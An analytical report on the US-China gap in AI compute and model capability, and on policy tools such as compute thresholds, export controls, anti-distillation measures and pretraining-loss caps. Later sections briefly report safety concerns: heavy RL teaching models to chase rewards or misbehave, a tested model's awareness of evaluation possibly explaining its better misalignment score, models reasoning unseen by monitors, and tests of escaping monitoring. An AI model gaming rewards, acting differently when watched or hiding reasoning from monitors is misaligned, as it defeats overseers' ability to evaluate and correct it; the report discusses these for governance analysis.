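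Liang also told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### What the models took to train

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Training K3 would take 27 times as much arithmetic if every token passed through the whole model.

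Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount the delivery company Meituan disclosed for its own model, LongCat 2.0. The costs below use the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for other Chinese developers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Cost of the pretraining run |
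|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $24 million ($12–54 million) |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | unknown (Chinese chips) |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^25 | $60 million ($29–134 million) |

The K3 figures may be too high. If Moonshot's data-saving method let it train K3 on 20 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost half as much. But these costs leave out RL, failed runs and experiments. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a programme's compute. If so, and if K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, the whole programme would have cost $300 million or more.

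V4 Pro's pretraining would have taken 10,000 H100s about 45 days at 25% utilisation. A developer with DeepSeek's resources could clearly manage a run of that size, but training a model as large as the largest American ones would be much harder. Liang said those models have about 800 billion active parameters. Training one on 33 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 times as much as V4 Pro, or a year on 20,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

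Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, in a run as large as V4 Pro's. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. The run would have taken about 33 days at 30% utilisation. In independent tests, LongCat performed close to the level of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

Domestic chips are least competitive at training. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of eight to ten recent Ascends in training but only three to five in answering users, because memory speed matters more for answering. A K3-sized run on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146), compared with five on the same number of GB300s. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming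 tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### How far behind the models are

The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so estimates of how far open models lag also describe China's leading developers fairly well. Epoch AI (2026) found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January. But eight points can correspond to a longer lag, as it does between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Frontier capability rises in jumps, so an open model can match a closed model that is only four months old and still be well short of the newest release.

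The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags in its own tests. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

CAISI's scale for V4 Pro makes the difference in ability easier to picture. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varies greatly from test to test:

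| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

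The UK's AISI found a shorter lag in hacking. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI, quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI tracks this gap because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same capabilities without safeguards (AISI 2026).

The lag grows somewhat on long, multi-step attacks. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks attacking a browser component, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best models did so on about 20. UK AISI and CAISI describe these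 results as preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the browser tasks alone.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months.

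| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General capability, V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| General capability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months |
| Cyber, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, July 2026 (leaked minutes) | 12–18 months |

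### Whether the gap is widening

The estimates differ on whether China's lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose by a month. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's test of V4 Pro as a sign that China was losing ground, but CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag. The two AI institutes and Epoch AI use different tests, so differences between their estimates are weak evidence that the lag has changed.

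Even a large change in relative compute would be hard to see in these numbers. By the formula above, halving a follower's share of compute adds only two or three months to its lag, which is less than the difference between Epoch AI's general estimate and CAISI's. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. A six-month lag equals seven ECI points when the frontier gains 14 a year, and nearly ten when it gains 19.

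### Why the lag is so short

DeepSeek believes it gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies. If so, its compute alone would put it 9 to 13 months behind them. Measured lags are shorter, at 4 to 8 months, which would be expected of a developer with between a fourteenth and two-fifths of the leader's compute. The difference needs an explanation, unless DeepSeek is right that it trails by 12 to 18 months.

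Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. PortBench is private, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are available only to a few outsiders. V4 Pro did much worse on both. *How far behind are open models?* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

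Training for the tests may not be the only reason. When the best model scores 100%, a weaker one is likely to be close behind even if its developer didn't train it for the test. This weakens the comparison in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the American lead in model performance below three percentage points, according to The Next Web (2026). V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by three points in school mathematics but by 34 points on PortBench.

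Private tests can instead understate what Chinese models can do. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own servers and reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. Its estimate of eight months is probably the most reliable for that model.

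More efficient methods explain some of the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported that the small V4 Flash knew much less than V4 Pro and attributed this to its having fewer parameters. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a base model that matched V4 Pro's on knowledge with far fewer parameters per token, and credited better selection of training data. Moonshot has published a change to the connections between layers that saves 20% of training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and told eWeek that all the gains came from more RL and artificial training environments (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

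These are real improvements, but they shorten the lag only if American developers lack equally good methods, and American developers can read Moonshot's papers too. Magic's results also suggest that the recipes behind V4 Pro and Kimi K2 were far from the most efficient possible. Chinese developers are probably very good at using scarce chips, but that doesn't mean they are more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic.

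Distillation also gives some developers part of the benefit of American compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason K3 did much worse in hacking than on general tests. A student model learns best the skills shown in its teacher's outputs, and American companies restrict their models' help with cyberattacks. But a lack of RL on hacking tasks would produce the same pattern.

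Finally, the lags are measured mainly from when American companies release their models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, a follower that seems six months behind is nine months behind. Some models are never released to the general public. On CAISI's browser-attack test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use at the time, scored 57%. According to Stellar Moments, Z.ai founder Tang Jie made the same point by comparing closed American models to a competitor of whom one sees only the lengthening shadow.

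On harder tests, Chinese models lag by about as much as the compute gap predicts. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which predicts a lag of six to nine months, and CAISI measured lags of six and eight months. The agreement is partly luck, because much of that compute isn't used for frontier models and the growth rates are uncertain. Still, it undermines the argument that Chinese models would be much further behind if chips mattered. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert finds it puzzling that American companies can't pull away despite having far more resources. Shared methods that improve every year are enough to explain much of their failure to do so.

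### What holds Chinese developers back

Liang told investors that differences in talent, models and applications all come down to computing power. Founders raising money have a reason to say they lack only money for chips, but the claim fits other evidence. Junyang Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that American compute for frontier research may be ten to a hundred times as large as China's, according to Stellar Moments.

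The shortage probably affects large pretraining runs most directly. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all of its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. Under the same assumptions as before, the pretraining run itself would cost only about $400 million. His claim makes sense only if it includes experiments, RL and the chips to serve the model, or if DeepSeek would have to buy a whole cluster at inflated prices.

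Liang was less worried about exploratory research. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation, he says that early work on new ideas takes few chips and mainly needs people to think about the problem. This does not contradict Lin, because the compute is needed to test promising ideas near full size. A company with 20,000 chips can have as many ideas as OpenAI but can't test as many of them at scale.

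In the transcript, Liang also discussed an obstacle other than chips, calling expert-written training data the main gap in post-training and saying that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. In one answer, Liang said such data was too expensive for DeepSeek to buy on the American scale. In another, Liang said the limit was time, because Chinese companies had started seriously only half a year earlier, and that more money or chips would not speed them up. Liang expected Chinese developers to have largely solved the problem within a year, which would remove part of the present lag without any new chips.

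Moonshot ran out of compute after K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek seems better able to serve its customers. Cunningham estimates that its 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, and that its paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion. That would leave Nvidia chips free for training.

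### Inputs that differ together

Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips, so comparing them with American developers does not isolate the effect of having fewer chips. American companies received $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, and Chinese companies received $12.4 billion. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, DeepSeek's $7.4 billion would have lasted about ten weeks. Without export controls, DeepSeek could have bought better chips, but not nearly as many as the leading American developers.

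China also divides its chips among more companies. Liang counted perhaps three serious developers of foundation models in the United States and "far too many" in China, all doing the same work, and expected three or four to survive. If the leading Chinese developers merged, the lag could shorten even if the country's total number of chips stayed the same.

The restrictions have also been incomplete. Chinese developers have bought some chips legally, smuggled others and rented more, so their record shows what they can do with a reduced supply, not how they would do with domestic chips alone. Meituan's LongCat comes closest to using only domestic chips, but the company's inexperience may explain the model's weaker results just as well as the chips do.

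All these developers are also followers. A shortage that delays a follower by six months could delay the leaders much longer, because they have no one ahead of them to learn from.

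## Laws and controls aimed at single stages

Governments use export controls on chips, among other measures, to influence AI through a single stage of its development. Some laws regulate models according to the compute that went into them, and American officials have tried to stop distillation. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit on pretraining loss. Each approach depends on an assumption about where capability comes from.

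### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold because of their test results or number of users.

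California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Illinois has a similar law inspired by SB 53 (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

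The thresholds in these laws determine which models need closer attention, but they don't limit the size of a training run. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them in 2024 as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how many FLOP a run will take before it starts, whereas a capability test needs a trained model. Counting FLOP also takes little effort, and a threshold spares the many developers that could never afford such a large run from further scrutiny. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large pretraining runs suited regulators because they needed scarce inputs that officials could track, and because capability rose fairly predictably with scale. But Caputo warns that developers were already turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning.

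In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds for treating training compute as a measure of a model's potential for harm. Small models often outperform older ones trained with far more compute, and FLOP counts leave out what a model gains from tools and longer reasoning. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the frontier advances, combined with other measures of risk.

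Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos support compute thresholds, but in 2025 they described four loopholes. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to train another, enlarge a small trained model, or spend more compute when running the model. For example, a company could distil a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train into one that takes 5 × 10^24. The second model may keep much of the first one's ability, but its training run falls below both thresholds. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this case by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

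A fixed threshold also changes in meaning as methods improve. If efficiency grows r-fold a year, a result that once took C FLOP takes

C / r^t

after t years. President Biden's order used 10^26 in 2023. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, matching a model of that size now takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is already below the EU's threshold. At tenfold a year it takes only 10^23.

A government that worries about a particular dangerous ability should therefore keep lowering its threshold, while one that wants to cover only the leading developers may have to raise it as their training runs grow. A single threshold cannot serve both aims for long, and much of the dispute over where to set it comes from people having different aims.

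### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less. The models below that level included some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training.

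Anthropic had given a similar hint in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, many of its later models were evidently still below the threshold.

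Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same forum thread. Nesov, who is guessing as an outsider, considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient. An equally good model would then take about 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure weakens SB 53 more for individual models than for Anthropic as a company. The law covers a developer once it trains one model above the threshold, so one large Fable model would be enough to cover Anthropic. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about safety incidents apply only to models above the threshold. McCandlish says the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

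Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. This is consistent with the fact that only a small share of research spending goes to final training runs.

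The 10^26 threshold also misses the leading Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and Kimi K3 probably took between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. The EU's threshold covers K3 and perhaps V4 Pro, depending on how much compute DeepSeek used after pretraining.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, Sacks had made the same complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which would eventually cover far smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's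 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

The comparison with 10^27 has looked weaker since the disclosure, because some frontier models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. But Sacks has a point about the future. At the chip prices assumed earlier for DeepSeek, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million, which few start-ups can spend on one model. If the cost fell by 30% a year, it would be $6 million after four years. A revenue test like California's would answer much of this objection. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall below a higher threshold.

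International agreements face a harder problem because a government could train a model in secret. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed slowdown under which developers would publish their better methods while inspectors watched every cluster large enough to use them. At the H100 speeds used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so about 8,000 chips could finish it in a year. A government could hide that many chips far more easily than a gigawatt site, and the published methods would let it skip most of the experiments. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities need, which nobody knows yet.

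### Thresholds for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws cover companies instead of models. A law could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The threshold would count spending on experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and reinforcement learning, and a company couldn't avoid it by splitting its work into smaller training runs. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only a tenth of that went to the final training runs that a model threshold counts.

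A spending test works less well for companies behind the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent under $220 million on R&D compute in the years covered by their listing documents. Neither would have reached $1 billion on compute alone, although both release strong models that anyone can download. A revenue test would miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no product. A law could combine a spending test for leading companies with a capability test for any model that other companies release.

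### Export controls

The United States and the Netherlands restrict several parts of the chip supply to China:

| What they restrict | Main steps | Stage affected first |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands has withheld export licences since 2019 | Dies on the most advanced processes |
| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch licences for the better models since 2023, and for more models since 2024 | Dies on older processes |
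| Chip-making services | US limits on what TSMC and others may make for Chinese designers, tightened in January 2025 | Dies from foreign factories |
| HBM | US controls on separately sold stacks since December 2024 | Chinese-made accelerators |
| Finished AI chips | US controls since October 2022, tightened in 2023 and partly relaxed in January 2026 | All work that runs on the chips |

The rules for finished chips show how a technical limit can favour one stage over another. Since 2023, the main US measure has been total processing performance:

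TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or above, and a lower limit applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to do 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400, but gave it faster memory, which reads 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. With the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, an H20 could write 57 tokens a second for a single user and an H100 could write 48.

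The rule was therefore based on the assumption that arithmetic was what mattered, which was fair for pretraining but poor for answering users and generating attempts in RL, where memory often limits speed. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer. Under the policy of January 2026, officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, but its newer B200 meets neither.

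A limit on chips affects much more of a developer's work than a limit on one training run. A developer with 100,000 chips that divided them roughly as OpenAI did in 2025 would use 50,000 to serve customers, 45,000 for experiments and other research, and 5,000 for final training runs. A law that halved the size of the final runs would free 2,500 chips, which the developer could move to RL or experiments. If the developer instead lost half of all its chips, it could keep its whole research programme only by shutting down almost all service to customers, who pay for much of the research.

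How soon a control has an effect depends on its place in the chain. A ban on finished chips reduces what a buyer can install that year. The HBM rules worked more slowly because Chinese companies had stockpiled memory, but memory now limits Huawei's output. Restrictions on lithography will matter more once Chinese factories make enough HBM. If Washington relaxed the HBM rules and kept the lithography rules, Huawei could probably still make many more processors within a year or two, since it seems to have spare dies.

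Despite chip controls, Chinese models trail American ones by well under a year on most measures. Halving a follower's compute adds only two or three months to that lag, as long as the follower can keep using the leader's methods. The loss of compute has a much larger effect on how widely the follower can use its models. A country with an eighth of the chips might have models only six to eight months behind, but it can run far fewer agents at once. The controls therefore limit the amount of AI work in China more than they limit what the best Chinese model can do on a single problem.

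Chinese companies can also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The controls do not directly limit what American developers can build.

The US government also briefly applied export controls to a finished model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026. Such controls restrict access to a model regardless of how much compute its developer used.

### Measures against distillation

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. US officials later singled out Moonshot, and in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on six companies. Developers can use an advisory to learn what to look for, but it doesn't require the companies it names to stop.

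There is little sign that the memorandum deterred anyone. Nearly all of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September took place between May and July, after the White House published the memorandum. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February.

These measures are based on the assumption that Chinese developers follow so quickly in large part because they learn from American models' answers. Nobody has measured how much those answers help. Even with a complete block, Chinese developers would still have their own pretraining and RL, and strong open-weight models to learn from. A block would probably lengthen their lag by a few months at most, and by less for a company that already has good reasoning data.

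American developers can do more about distillation than the government can. They can hide their models' reasoning, close suspicious accounts and delay the release of their best models, but delay costs them revenue and hidden reasoning makes the models less useful to honest customers. The government's strongest option is to punish companies that distill American models, for example by cutting off their access to American chips or cloud services. This would use control over compute to discourage copying, so its effect would depend on how much those companies still relied on American hardware.

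### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it accounts for gains in training efficiency. A developer that finds a recipe three times as efficient can reach a lower loss with the same FLOP.

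Pachocki also argues that loss sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, stays informative as models improve. A developer can measure it before RL begins, when it may give warning of abilities nobody has tested yet. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural metric for setting limits.

Pachocki names several difficulties, including how to compare companies. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could make these comparisons fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

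Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure gains from RL. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, and allowed o3, with a loss of 0.902. Yet o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, because open-weight models with equal loss improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. This assumes that the result also holds for closed models. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a one-year cap would then still allow about seven points of progress, and could allow more because developers would move people and chips from pretraining to RL. Ivanov still thinks that halving the pace would be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount.

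Developers could also make their loss look worse than it should. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text with a Z in it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test text, its average loss would rise by nearly

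0.01 × 13.8 = 0.14.

That is almost as much as OpenAI's loss has been falling in a year, even at its recent rapid rate.

Ordinary technical choices can have a similar effect. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changes to the last phase of pretraining, extra training goals and methods that do not predict the next token. Some of these could raise the measured loss without making the model worse after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a high figure doesn't hurt the company's sales. By contrast, to lower its score on an index like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant tricks, but admit that it may be unclear which changes count as cheating.

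Kaplan's most serious objection concerns safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would probably put smaller base models through much heavier RL. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, they scored as follows:

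| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of RL, which a cap would change.

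Better pretraining carries its own safety risk, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well, and considers heavy RL on capped base models the greater risk. No published experiment compares the two risks directly.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a loss limit, even a simple one, because it would slow progress and developers could improve the rules later. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capability could rise very quickly. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. They would therefore like the limit to cover research on pretraining methods as well as the training of large models.

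Anthropic has taken a smaller step in the same direction. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Anthropic can continue its RL and experiments during the delay.

### Limits on use and tests of finished models

Thresholds based on a model's training compute or loss don't account for how much compute people later use to run it. OpenAI's early o3 did better on ARC-AGI-1 with a larger inference budget, but it would fall on the same side of such a threshold at every budget. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that growth in inference could undermine these thresholds. Growth in inference could also make stolen or freely published models less useful to people with few chips, which would make control over chips more important.

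Inference is harder to regulate than training, because a harmful task can look like ordinary work and a user can spread it over many accounts. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number of chips. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring identity checks on foreign customers and reports on large training runs. A similar rule could cover large inference jobs. Developers can also reserve their most expensive settings for vetted customers. For an open-weight model, only the company that supplies the chips could apply such a limit.

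Under Larsen and Dean's compute reallocation proposal, developers would move chips away from research that makes AI more capable. The proposal covers experiments and RL as well as final runs, so a company could not comply by moving work from one to another. Inspectors would also need to be able to tell capability research from safety work. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could move the chips back, which would suddenly speed up its progress. Anthropic has proposed regular reports on compute, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

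Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists the proposed measures: overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. A capability score has the advantage of reflecting gains from every stage, including stages that lawmakers have not thought of.

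Tests can be unreliable too, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and its score depends on the tools and computing budget it gets. For example, a regulator that tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the standard software would have greatly underestimated its abilities. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore give a model at least the tools and computing budget that a well-funded attacker could provide.

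When models are tested also matters. In November 2026, the strongest model Anthropic was using internally scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4, a difference of about six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A law that requires tests only before release would not cover a model used only internally, even though its developer could already be using it for AI research.

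Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff, according to 机器之心. Amodei has also suggested that a developer wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Evaluators could then test the model before it helped build its successor.
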